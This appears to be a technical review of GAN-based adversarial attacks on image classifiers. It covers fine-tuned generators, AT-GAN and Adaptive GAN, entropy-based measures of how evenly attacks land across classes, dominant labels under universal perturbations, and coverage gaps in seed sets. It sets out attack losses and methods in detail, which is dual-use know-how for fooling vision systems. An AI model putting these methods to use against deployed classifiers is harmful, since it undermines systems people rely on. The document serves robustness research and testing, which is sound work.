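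### Changing the generator instead

Song and colleagues' attacker has to run a new search for every image. In 2019, Dunn and colleagues did this work during training instead, adjusting the generator's weights until its ordinary outputs fooled the target classifier.

Their losses compare logits. Write f_c for the victim's logit for class c, y for the intended class and t for the target class:

$$\ell_{\text{untargeted}} = f_y - \max_{c \neq y} f_c \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{targeted}} = \max_{c \neq t} f_c - f_t$$

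Each loss is the margin by which the attack is failing, so it turns negative when the attack succeeds. Here are the values for a generated cat, using the same two sets of cat, dog and bird logits as in the first example.

| Logits (cat, dog, bird) | Untargeted | Target: dog | Target: bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.4, 1.7, 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.7 |

The untargeted loss equals the loss for the target "dog" in both rows. The bird logit doesn't affect the untargeted loss unless it exceeds the dog logit, so training on this picture with the untargeted loss lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit. Only the loss for the target "bird" trains the network to raise the bird logit.

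Adding either loss to the ordinary GAN loss and training from scratch worked badly. Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of the added loss and the GAN loss and found that they came to point in almost opposite directions, so a step that made the pictures more adversarial made them less realistic.

They reduced the conflict by first training the GAN normally, then *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing to train a finished network for a new purpose. Fine-tuning started from realistic pictures, and the gradients conflicted much less. They also replaced the sum of the losses with a product:

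$$\ell_{\text{finetune}} = s(\ell_{\text{ordinary}}) \cdot s(\ell_{\text{attack}}), \qquad s(\ell) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{\ell} & \text{if } \ell \leq 0 \\ 2 + \ell & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function s flattens out once a loss is low enough. At a margin of 1.0, where the attack is failing, s has a slope of 1. At −0.3 the slope is 0.74, and at −3 it is only 0.05, so there is little to gain from fooling the victim more thoroughly.

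Even then, the attack tended to dominate training, so nearly all the outputs fooled the victim but looked noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore used the combined loss on a random tenth of the training steps, a fraction they call the *attack rate*, and the ordinary GAN loss on the rest. Raising the attack rate produces more successful attacks but less realistic outputs.

### Results on digits

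The attacks mainly targeted five MNIST classifiers with proven resistance to small perturbations, and the human tests covered one of these. People saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled it, both for untargeted attacks and on average for targeted attacks. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 66% for untargeted attacks and 58% for targeted ones. Fine-tuning produced far more misclassified images, and a larger share of them were valid. Before fine-tuning, many of the misclassified images were presumably malformed digits.

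The images were about as realistic as those of Song and colleagues. When workers had to say which of two digits was generated, they wrongly chose the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the earlier method on the same classifier. To check that the generator wasn't copying its training data, Dunn and colleagues picked ten outputs that resembled training images and measured the distance to the nearest training image. The largest change to any pixel was 0.838 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the usual limit of 0.1.

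Transfer depended heavily on the receiving classifier. One of the proven classifiers mislabelled 48.0% to 67.8% of the images built against the others. The remaining five, including one ordinary network, mislabelled 1.3% to 47.6%, with most rates under 20%.

Dunn and colleagues estimate, by counting passes through the networks, that a fine-tuned generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster than the noise search. A search takes 100 to 500 iterations, each with a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the victim, which makes 400 to 2,000 passes per picture. A fine-tuned generator needs one forward pass. The count leaves out the fine-tuning itself, which took 45,000 iterations for one digit generator.

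### The BigGAN trial

To test the method on ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned BigGAN, then the best image generator for that dataset, against the classifier ResNet-152. For untargeted attacks, the classifier mislabelled over 99% of the outputs within 40 gradient steps, whereas training BigGAN from scratch takes about 100,000. Each step took about 100 times as long as a step on MNIST, but the attack needed only about a hundredth as many, so the total computing time was similar.

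Targeted attacks were much harder. After about 100 steps, the classifier assigned a little over 10% of the outputs to the chosen target. The team repeated this for only a handful of the 1,000 classes, including tabby cat, slug, orange and church, and each target needed its own fine-tuning run.

The pictures also became much worse, and their Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12. This score is high when a separate classifier confidently assigns each picture to one class and the whole batch covers many classes. Dunn and colleagues compare the drop to going from slightly better than the best generators of mid-2018 back to those of mid-2017. They suggest that longer fine-tuning might restore some of the realism, but they didn't test this.

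They ran their human labelling test on digits only. The 99% and 10% figures are therefore rates at which the victim's answer differed from the intended class or matched the target, and nobody measured how many of the pictures still showed the intended class. Because the quality fell so far, the rates of valid attacks could be much lower. The trial does show that the method can run on a large generator, which answers a doubt another reviewer had raised about Song and colleagues' approach.

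### Can a classifier learn to resist invented inputs?

The same reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper suggested training the classifier on the generated attacks. Dunn and colleagues tried this on MNIST in rounds. In each round, they reset the GAN to its pretrained state, fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps against the current classifier, and added 80,000 of its attacks to a growing training set. They then trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of this set correctly.

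In the first few rounds, fine-tuning the generator always brought the share of outputs that fooled the classifier back above 80%. After 30 rounds, the classifier was still learning to handle the old attacks, and the generator was still learning new ones in response. By contrast, Song and colleagues' attacks quickly stopped working when a classifier trained on them. Their generator never changes, so once a classifier labels its pictures correctly, the search can't find new attacks.

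This is good evidence that a generator which adapts is harder to defend against, but weaker evidence that it kept finding real mistakes for all 30 rounds. For this experiment, the team raised the attack rate from 0.1 to 0.4, which favours fooling the classifier over producing realistic digits. They report only the classifier's labels, so some of the later "attacks" may have been digits that people would also have misread.

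Dunn, Kroening and colleagues used generated inputs for software testing in a follow-up paper, *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They planted faults in networks and found them with new images that varied in shape, position, texture and colour. Methods that stay close to existing images missed these faults.

### AT-GAN and Adaptive GAN

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, also fine-tune a trained generator, but they keep the original for comparison. For each noise vector and intended class, the new generator has to make the victim predict the target while producing nearly the same picture as the original:

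$$L = \alpha\, H\big(f(G_{\text{attack}}(z, y)),\, y_t\big) + \beta\, \big\lVert G_{\text{original}}(z, y) + \rho - G_{\text{attack}}(z, y) \big\rVert_2$$

H is the cross-entropy between the victim's output and the target class, and ρ is small random noise. If the original generator produces a good 3, a nearby picture should still be a 3. This stage needs no discriminator.

Wang and colleagues tested AT-GAN on 16 MNIST classifiers, combining four architectures with four kinds of training. The classifiers mislabelled 90.0% to 99.9% of AT-GAN's images, and 43.6% to 87.8% of the images the team made by running Song and colleagues' search. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, the search did better than AT-GAN on three of the 16 classifiers. AT-GAN took 0.2 seconds to make 1,000 images, while the search took at least two and a half minutes. A single-step gradient attack took 0.3 seconds,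 so here too the generator is only slightly faster than the fastest alternative.

Wang and colleagues report no human labelling test, so these rates are not comparable with the 80% or 88.8% that people confirmed in the other studies. They show sample pictures and mark some as unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues object that AT-GAN's results rely on the unlikely assumption that every picture keeps its intended class. They also argue that the distance penalty prevents the generator from moving far enough to get around a new defence.

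The AT-GAN paper gives a theoretical argument that its attacks should be as realistic and diverse as real data. It claims that if each new picture is close enough to the one from the original generator, the two distributions of pictures must nearly coincide. But the proof treats a small distance between pictures as a small difference between probability densities. If every picture shifts slightly, the new generator may never produce any of the original pictures, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used in the theorem, can then be infinite. Even if the proof held, the theorem would not show how diverse the victim classifier's wrong answers are.

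*Adaptive GAN* is the method in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, from 2018. It adds an attack loss to the ordinary GAN loss, as Dunn and colleagues did a year later, but the attack loss counts only the pictures that the victim does not yet assign to the target:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} I\big(f(x_n) \neq t\big) \cdot J\big(f(x_n),\, t\big)$$

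J is the classification loss for target t, and I is 1 while the attack on picture x_n is failing and 0 once it succeeds. In an experiment with the target "2", the generator trained without I drifted towards real pictures of the target class. Its 1s and 7s grew spots at the top and bottom and began to look like 2s. With I, the distortion largely went away.

Adaptive GAN caused the intended error in 64.2% of cases against the public MNIST challenge classifier and 61.9% against its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The best perturbation attacks in the paper's comparison scored 10.38% and 52.94%, but they were limited in how much they could change an image, so the gap doesn't show that Adaptive GAN is a better attack. The paper reports no human labelling test and describes some of its CIFAR-10 pictures as unconvincing. The method needs a new training run for each target class, even though the paper's diagram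 shows the target class as an input to the generator.

| Method | What the attacker adjusts | What holds the picture to its intended class | Work for a new target class | Human labelling test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues | The noise vector | Fixed generator; auxiliary classifier on SVHN and CelebA | A new search for each picture | Yes |
| Dunn and colleagues | The generator's weights | Ordinary GAN loss | Another fine-tuning run | Digits only |
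| AT-GAN | The generator's weights | Distance from the original generator's picture | Another fine-tuning run | None reported |
| Adaptive GAN | The generator's weights | Ordinary GAN loss | Another training run | None reported |

### What the intended class controls

With any of these methods, the attacker can request equal numbers of every class. This spreads the attacks across the rows of the grid of intended and predicted classes, though less evenly than the requests. Song and colleagues made 1,000 untargeted images of each digit against one of the proven classifiers, and people confirmed that about 968 of the 8s but only 483 of the 1s showed the intended digit.

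The intended class does not control which wrong class the classifier predicts. The untargeted losses of Song and colleagues, Dunn and colleagues, and AT-GAN all use the highest-scoring wrong class. If this makes attacks cluster in certain predicted classes, the human tests wouldn't reveal it, because Song and colleagues and Dunn and colleagues break down their untargeted success rates only by intended digit.

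To cover every target class, both groups had to choose the targets themselves and work through them one by one. Song and colleagues collected 100 MNIST images for each of the 90 pairs of true class and target class, including the 0s labelled 1 that Dunn and colleagues' generators never produced. It isn't clear whether those attacks were missing because of the classifier or the generator, since the two groups attacked different classifiers, and Dunn and colleagues set a time limit while Song and colleagues could restart their search until it succeeded.

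## Why do attacks land on only some classes, and how is that measured?

To measure class coverage, a tester counts how many successful attacks the victim classifier assigned to each class i. Dividing each count by the total gives that class's share, qᵢ.

### Turning the shares into a score

Suppose a classifier has ten classes. One class receives 0.4 of the successful attacks and another 0.2. Two classes receive 0.1 each, two receive 0.05 each, and the last four receive 0.025 each.

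The simplest measure is the share of classes reached, which is the number of classes with at least one successful attack, divided by K. In this example it is ten out of ten. But this measure counts a class with one successful attack the same as a class with thousands.

A stricter measure is the smallest number of classes that together account for 95% of the predictions. Adding the classes' shares from largest to smallest gives running totals of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.925 and 0.95, so the count is eight.

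*Entropy* takes account of every share:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \ln q_i$$

The entropy is zero when all the attacks land on one class and reaches its maximum, ln K, when they are spread evenly. A class with no hits adds nothing. In the example, the largest class adds 0.37 and the next adds 0.32. The two classes that each have a 0.1 share of the attacks add 0.46 together, the two with 0.05 add 0.30, and the four with 0.025 add 0.37. The total is 1.82.

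Entropy is easier to interpret when converted to the *effective number of classes*, e^H. Here, an entropy of 1.82 gives about 6.2, so the attacks are as spread out as if they fell evenly on 6.2 classes. The table compares this example with a much more lopsided attack and a perfectly even one.

| Measure | The example | One class at 0.91, nine at 0.01 | Ten classes at 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
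| Classes reached | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Classes that hold 95% | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Entropy | 1.82 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| Effective number of classes | 6.2 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Entropy ÷ ln K | 0.79 | 0.22 | 1 |

The lopsided attack lands on every class, and it takes five classes to account for 95% of its predictions. Only the entropy-based measures make it obvious that this attack is barely more varied than one that always lands on the same class.

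Software testers call the measure in the last row *output impartiality*, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), whose printed formula lacks the minus sign. Dividing by ln K puts every classifier's score between 0 and 1, but the same score below 1 corresponds to a smaller share of the classes when K is larger. A score of 0.79 corresponds to 6.2 effective classes out of 10 (62%), but to about 230 out of 1,000 (23%).

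None of these measures describes how varied the pictures are. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) treats class balance and input variety in a test suite as separate dimensions. The scores also depend on which pictures the tester attacks. If most of them show cats, "dog" may be the most common result because dogs resemble cats, so it's best to start with equal numbers from every class.

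For targeted attacks, the tester can measure the success rate for each target class and report the lowest, called the *worst per-class success rate*. An average can hide a failure like the one on Baluja and Fischer's volcano target. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested transferred attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using five of the classes as targets. Against a ResNet, the average success rate over the five targets was 68.9%, but the rate was 95.3% for "bicycle" and only 14.6% for "road".

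A class's low rate may depend on the classifier, though. The same method reached "road" 93.1% of the time against ViT, which has a different architecture. The paper suggests that some classes depend on colours or other coarse features that are hard to imitate with small perturbations, and perhaps classifiers differ in how much they rely on these features.

### What zero hits can prove

If a class never turns up, its true share might be zero, or it might just be small. The chance that n independent attacks all miss a class with share q is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives

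$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Suppose a tester runs 300 successful attacks and never sees "bird". The tester can then be 95% confident that the share for "bird" is below 1%, but cannot conclude that the generator never produces it.

An even spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give each class 0.1% of successful attacks. Showing that a class's share is below 0.1% takes 3,000 successful attacks with none landing on that class. This bound of 3/n, where n is the number of successful attacks, applies only to one class chosen in advance. To bound all 1,000 classes at once with the same confidence, the tester has to use about 10/n.

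Small samples make coverage look worse than it is. A perfectly even generator that produces 1,000 successful attacks on a 1,000-class victim will miss about 368 classes by chance, and even with 5,000 attacks it will miss about seven. The effective number will also be too low, at around 560 instead of 1,000 after 1,000 attacks. The paper *NPC* (2022) reports a similar problem in software testing. Some of its suites of 100 inputs scored poorly on output impartiality because the classifier gave the same output for most of them, and the scores became more stable with 500 inputs.

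These calculations apply to one trained generator. A second training run from different starting weights might produce a generator whose attacks land most often on different classes, and no number of samples from the first generator would reveal this.

### Attacks often stay near the original class

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked an MNIST classifier with untargeted projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The classifier labelled 39.3% of the attacked 0s as 6 and 39.5% of the attacked 7s as 3. An even spread over the nine wrong digits would have put 11.1% in each.

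To explain why attacks land on only some classes, Zheng and colleagues trained a generator to turn the classifier's internal features back into pictures. The pictures for an attacked 0 gradually changed into a 6 that reused most of the original strokes, and those for an attacked 7 bent into a 3. The team concluded that attacks can move existing strokes more easily than they can build new ones.

The pattern is similar for photographs. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) found that a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled almost half of the attacked dogs as cats and over 40% of the attacked cats as dogs.

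The largest of these studies, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021), started with 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. It collected 289,244 adversarial inputs that were made using one network and also fooled a second. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong class the second network chose was already among its top five guesses for the unaltered photograph. One of those five is the correct class, so each of these attacks landed on one of the four wrong classes, out of 999, that the network had ranked highest for that photograph.

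Many of the errors were also fairly mild. In ImageNet, 84.6% of the attacked canine images were misclassified as another canine. Since 130 of the 1,000 classes are canines, a wrong class picked at random would be a canine about 13% of the time. For birds, the figures were 71.4% and about 6%. Images of manufactured objects stayed within their own group less often than images of living things. These figures describe transferred attacks, which may produce different classes on the network they were built for. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as a successful attack.

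These studies show that attacks cluster in certain pairs of classes, but clustered attacks can still cover every class. Carlini and Wagner's rule of changing each digit to the next one up uses only 10 of the 90 pairs, yet it reaches all ten classes. Coverage suffers when pictures of many different classes are all misclassified as the same class.

### Dominant labels

Universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every picture, tend to push pictures into a few classes. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a pattern that changed no pixel by more than 10 brightness steps out of 255. It changed GoogLeNet's prediction on 78.9% of the ImageNet validation photographs. The team then drew an arrow from each class to the class where most of its pictures ended up. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly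 all of them pointed to a single class, which the team called a *dominant label*.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a later paper with almost the same title, again found dominant labels on VOC2012, a smaller collection of photographs. It also found strong links between similar classes such as cats and dogs, so the two kinds of clustering can occur together.

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured the dominance as the share of all predictions that went to the most common classes. Their universal perturbation had the same budget of 10 brightness steps.

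| Classifier | Most common class | Five most common classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| DeiT-B | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 96.0% |

Before the attack, each class held about 0.1% of the predictions. After it, the effective number of classes on VGG16 was at most about 2, even if the predictions outside the top class were spread as evenly as possible. These shares of predictions include images that the attack failed to change, so the clustering is slightly stronger among the successes alone.

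A universal pattern adds the same shapes to every picture, so we would expect some clustering on certain classes, but an attack that adapts to each picture can cluster too. In the preprint *Almost for Free* (May 2026), Warnecke and Rieck trained small image filters of the kind photo editors use to sharpen or blur. The filter computes each pixel's change from the pixels around it, so different pictures receive different changes. Training rewarded any change in the victim classifier's original answer and penalised large filter values.

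Warnecke and Rieck looked at which classes the successful attacks on ResNet-50 landed on with a five-by-five-pixel filter. They compared two strengths, with typical changes of about 8 and 25 brightness steps.

| Smaller changes | Share of outcomes | Larger changes | Share of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window screen | 39.1% | Swing | 20.1% |
| Second-placed class | 1.6% | Mountain bike | 10.4% |
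| Spider web | 1.0% | Dung beetle | 3.0% |
| Harp | 0.8% | Pinwheel | 2.8% |
| Shopping basket | 0.7% | Paddle | 2.5% |

Under the stricter setting, "window screen" made up about 40% of the outcomes. Classes outside the top five made up 57%, and none of them could have held more than 0.7%, so there must have been dozens of them. The preprint doesn't give the total number of classes reached, because the sentence that should report it still has the placeholders X and Y.

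### Does the loss reward the nearest error?

An untargeted loss pays the same for every wrong class, so one obvious explanation is that the attack takes the cheapest one.

Hou and colleagues show how this works for gradient attacks. A classifier's last layer has a vector of weights w for each class, and it computes a class's logit by comparing that vector with the picture's features. To raise the usual loss for a picture of class i, the gradient pushes the features in the direction

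$$\sum_{j \neq i} p_j \,(w_j - w_i)$$

where p_j is the victim's current probability for wrong class j. The push towards each wrong class is therefore proportional to the probability that class already has. (The lemma in the paper leaves out the −w_i, which pushes the picture away from its true class.)

A small initial lead of one class over another grows as the attack proceeds. In the cat photograph from the first section, dog started with a weight of 0.24 and bird with 0.09, a ratio of 2.7. By the time the attack had flipped the prediction, dog had 0.52 and bird still had 0.09, a ratio of about 5.5.

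The formula doesn't guarantee that an attack lands on the most similar class. If cats and dogs share many features, w_dog and w_cat are close together, so the push from one towards the other is short. But the formula fits the evidence from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet well, and it explains why an attacker who doesn't choose a target class can still end up with a predictable one.

Hou and colleagues also trained a new victim classifier, with extra emphasis on the classes that it tends to confuse. The share of attacked dog images that it labelled as cats fell to 30.6%, as the explanation predicts. But the new classifier was also harder to fool in general, and fewer successful attacks would lower this share even if their distribution across classes stayed the same.

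Similarity to the original class explains dominant labels less well, since most photographs don't resemble a window screen. Part of the answer may be that a universal attack combines changes computed from many pictures. At each step, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm takes a picture that the current pattern doesn't fool, finds the smallest extra change that pushes it over any class boundary, and adds that change to the pattern. A class that is moderately close to thousands of pictures can accumulate more of these changes than a class that is very close to only a few. The same could happen with a generator.

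Yet FG-UAP produced some of the strongest clustering with a loss that doesn't involve classes. The loss favors perturbations that turn a picture's internal features away from their original direction. So clustering doesn't require a preference for the nearest error, though that preference is enough to cause it.

### Large regions and collapsed features

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesized that dominant labels occupy large regions in the space of possible images, but they didn't measure any regions. A classifier has to assign every combination of pixels to some class, even combinations that don't look like anything, and it may assign far more of them to some classes than to others. An attack that doesn't target a particular class would then tend to push images into the largest regions.

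If this explanation is right, the same classes should dominate a given victim model under different attacks. Ye and colleagues' results give this some support. Brain coral was the dominant class on VGG16, and it was also the easiest of the eleven target classes they tried with DF-UAP, a rival method that lets the attacker choose the target. GoogLeNet and VGG19 had the same dominant class.

The filter study, however, suggests that region size isn't the whole explanation, because the classes that attacks land on also depend heavily on the attack. Both settings targeted ResNet-50, so the regions were the same, but the two lists of top five classes didn't overlap. "Window screen" fell from 39.1% of the outcomes to less than 2.5% when the filter was allowed larger changes. Window screens, spider webs, harps and shopping baskets all have fine repeated lines, which a small filter can probably produce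 easily. Warnecke and Rieck didn't test this idea, and they looked at only one filter per setting, so a different training run might have produced a different most common class.

Ye and colleagues offer another explanation. Late in training, the features that a classifier computes just before its logits tend to converge on the average for each picture's class, a process called *neural collapse*. The pictures in a class are then almost interchangeable to the network, so a perturbation that moves one is likely to move the rest.

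The FG-UAP paper reports that its perturbation moves the features of most pictures in the same new direction, regardless of their content. When given the perturbation alone, each of the nine classifiers tested predicted its dominant label, the one it most often assigns to perturbed pictures. In effect, the classifier labels the perturbation instead of the photograph.

Neural collapse convincingly explains how pictures from many classes end up together, but it's less useful for predicting which class they end up in. It doesn't explain why the pattern resembles brain coral, or why the top class took 93% of predictions on VGG16 and 35% on AlexNet. Some of the supporting evidence is also close to a restatement of the result. Ye and colleagues found that features clustered more tightly after the attack, using the predicted classes as labels, but some tightening is likely once most pictures contain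 the same strong pattern and receive the same label.

Each explanation seems to fit a different kind of attack. Similarity and the nearest-error loss explain most of which classes an attack lands on when the attacker treats every picture separately. When one pattern, filter or generator is used on many pictures, the shared features it can most easily add seem to matter more. A trained generator falls between these cases, since it can adapt to each picture but uses the same parameters for all of them.

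### Are the missing classes out of reach?

All of these explanations concern which classes an attack prefers. A class that the attack never reaches might still be within range. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, a paper from June 2026, offer a theorem about how much farther an attacker has to go to reach a chosen class. It makes three assumptions:

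- Every picture is a point in the unit hypercube, with n values between 0 and 1.
- The density of pictures in each true class i never exceeds some finite limit Uᵢ.
- The classifier assigns every class a region with volume of at least V₀, and V₀ stays the same as n grows.

Take a random picture of class i and any target class j. With probability at least 1 − Uᵢe^(−πnγ), the classifier already labels the picture j or would do so after a change whose Euclidean length is just over

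$$\sqrt{n\gamma} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi} \ln \frac{1}{V_0}}$$

Here γ is an average squared change per value. An untargeted attack needs roughly the first term, and the second is the surcharge for choosing the class. (The paper's final bound doubles the surcharge, which makes no difference in the limit.)

The proof relies on the fact that, in high-dimensional space, nearly all of the cube lies within a modest distance of any region that takes up a fixed share of it, however small. The first term grows with n, while the added term stays constant.

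Suppose each class fills at least a thousandth of the cube and γ is 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 brightness steps. Choosing the class then adds 1.48 to the length. For a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture, n is 12,288 and the first term is 1.11, so choosing the class more than doubles the length and multiplies the squared change by 5.5. At 400 by 400 pixels, n is 480,000 and the first term is 6.93, so choosing the class adds only 21% to the length and multiplies the squared change by 1.5.

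The theorem also counts against the idea that region size decides which classes an attack can reach, because volume enters only through the square root of a logarithm. If the smallest region fills a tenth of the cube instead of a thousandth, the volume term falls from 1.48 to 0.86, a small change compared with the first term of 6.93.

However, real pictures violate the assumption about density. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each image class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the resolution rises. The limit Uᵢ then has to grow at least as fast, which pushes the guaranteed probability below zero, so the guarantee is empty. The authors acknowledge this. They consider the assumption about region volume reasonable when the number of classes K is fixed, since the average region has volume 1/K, but a classifier could still give some class a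 tiny region.

They therefore tested the prediction on photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 foods, and pictures from 10 image generators. At each resolution, they attacked the classifier that had best resisted untargeted attacks and measured the squared change that targeted and untargeted attacks each needed to succeed on 90% of pictures. The table gives the targeted figure divided by the untargeted one.

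| Pictures | Average target, 64 × 64 | Average target, 400 × 400 | Hardest target, 64 × 64 | Hardest target, 400 × 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegetable seeds | 3.82 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 3.15 |
| Foods | 3.56 | 2.63 | 5.46 | 4.41 |
| Image generators | 3.46 | 3.90 | 6.46 | 6.48 |

Because these are squared changes, a ratio of 4 means a perturbation twice as long. The ratio fell with resolution for seeds and foods, as the theorem predicts, but not for the image generators. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the exception to numerical noise, since the perturbations there were extremely small. Some extra perturbation was certainly still needed at 400 by 400 pixels, but the researchers checked every pair of original and target class and found none unattainable in practice.

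Ye and colleagues' targeted attacks on VGG16 support the same conclusion for ImageNet. Without a target, 93.3% of predictions went to brain coral. When they added a loss term for a chosen class and kept the same budget, the perturbation reached each of ten randomly chosen classes between 72.7% and 83.7% of the time. DF-UAP reached one of those classes only 24.3% of the time, but FG-UAP reached it 77.4% of the time, so the low rate was a failure of DF-UAP rather than evidence that the class was unreachable.

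When a generator never produces a class, the class may well be within reach, but the generator wasn't trained to seek it. But none of these studies tried all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the experiments on dimension had no fixed budget. A generator whose budget is just large enough for untargeted attacks could miss a class that needs four times the squared change. A tester can check by running a separate attack targeted at the missing class, within the generator's own budget. If the attack succeeds, the class was within reach and the problem probably lies in the generator's training. If it fails, the class may need a larger budget or a better attack.

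## What happens when a generator learns from an incomplete seed set?

Some generators learn mainly from stored adversarial inputs instead of from the victim classifier. The tester runs an existing attack, keeps the successful inputs as a seed set, and trains a GAN to produce more like them. This is useful when the existing attack is slow or when each query to the victim costs money. But the GAN can learn only about the classes that appear in the seed set.

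### How many classes turn up?

Suppose the attack lands on class i with share qᵢ and the tester collects n independent seeds. All n miss class i with probability (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ, so the class appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities gives the average number of classes in the seed set:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{classes reached}] = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(1 - (1 - q_i)^n\big)$$

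With 20 seeds and ten equally likely classes, each class has an 88% chance of appearing, so the seed set contains 8.8 classes on average. In the uneven example from the previous section, one class had a share of 0.4, one had 0.2, two had 0.1 each, two had 0.05 each and four had 0.025 each. The most common class is almost certain to appear, but each of the four rarest has only a 40% chance, and the average falls to 6.6 classes.

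| Seeds | Ten equal shares | The uneven example | One class at 0.91, nine at 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

These are averages, and a complete set is less likely than you might expect from them. Even if all ten classes are equally common, 20 seeds include every class only about 21% of the time.

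The problem is much worse with 1,000 classes and a strongly clustered attack. With Ye and colleagues' universal perturbation, 93.3% of VGG16's predictions were brain coral. Even if the rest were spread evenly across the other 999 classes, 1,000 seeds from that attack would cover only about 66 classes on average.

A tester who doesn't know the classes' shares can still estimate how much the seed set is missing. *Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) suggests Good–Turing estimation for correcting the observed frequencies of rare items. The simplest version estimates the total share of the missing classes as the fraction of seeds whose class appears exactly once. For 20 seeds in the uneven example, this estimate averages 13%, while on average 12% of further attacks would actually land on a class that the seed set lacks.

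### Missing pictures and missing predictions

A seed set can lack attacks on pictures of a certain class, which leaves an empty row in the grid of intended and predicted classes. It can also lack attacks that the victim assigns to a certain class, which leaves an empty column.

Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, picked five random images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and attacked VGG-16 using DLFuzz, a tool that looks for perturbations that cause an error and also activate as many of the network's units as possible. They found adversarial versions of only 48% of the images within their limit on perturbation size.

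The paper doesn't report which categories the failures came from. If every image failed independently 52% of the time, all five images would fail in about 38 categories, leaving those categories with no seeds. The true number could well be higher, because images of the same thing may be hard to attack for the same reason.

If each of the roughly 2,400 remaining images produced one successful attack, about 91 of the 1,000 classes would never appear as predictions, even if every class were equally likely each time. The predictions were probably less even than that, because DLFuzz pushes each image towards the classes that the attacked classifier already ranks highest for it.

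The tester can fill an empty row fairly easily by trying more photographs from that category or allowing a larger perturbation. More photographs may not help much with an empty column, because the victim can keep assigning them to the same wrong classes. To fill the column, the tester usually has to target the missing class.

### Why a GAN copies the gap

An ideal GAN reproduces its training distribution exactly, so any class missing from the seeds will also be missing from its output. Suppose the victim labels none of the seeds "bird". 90% of a generator's outputs follow the seed distribution, and the other 10% are excellent attacks that the victim labels "bird". The best discriminator outputs 0 for those attacks because they have zero density in the training data. The GAN objective, which the generator tries to lower, is then −1.31, compared with −1.39 if all the outputs had followed the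 seed distribution. The bird attacks raise the objective however well they fool the victim, because the objective doesn't include the victim.

The discriminator might still rate the generator's first bird attacks highly, because it has had no training on such pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator only has to be defined for pictures that occur in the training data or in the generator's output. Once bird attacks become common in that output, the discriminator learns to reject them.

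Axelrod and colleagues studied how far any method, whether or not it is a GAN, can enlarge a set of samples. Their "amplifier" receives n samples from an unknown distribution over at most k possible values and has to return a larger set. A checker that has the true distribution, but not the original samples, tries to distinguish this larger set from one of the same size drawn from the distribution. The best possible amplifier can add only about n/√k samples, up to a constant factor, before the checker can tell the difference. With 1,000 samples and 10,000 possible values, that is around ten extra samples. Roughly, the method that achieves this draws the extra samples from the original ones and shuffles everything together, so it never adds a value that was missing.

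This result covers the worst case, in which the values have no structure for an amplifier to exploit. Pictures have a lot of structure, so a GAN may be able to produce many useful variations on its seeds. But amplification adds no information to the original data, as Axelrod and colleagues point out, and the seeds contain no information about how to make the victim classify an image as "bird".

### Losing classes that the seeds contain

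Real GANs can also lose classes that are in the training data. In *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017) trained five kinds of GAN without labels on pictures from CelebA and from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. Each training set had the same number of pictures per class. They then used a classifier to count the generated pictures in each class. Every GAN favoured some classes. With three LSUN classes the output was fairly balanced, but with five, some classes nearly vanished.

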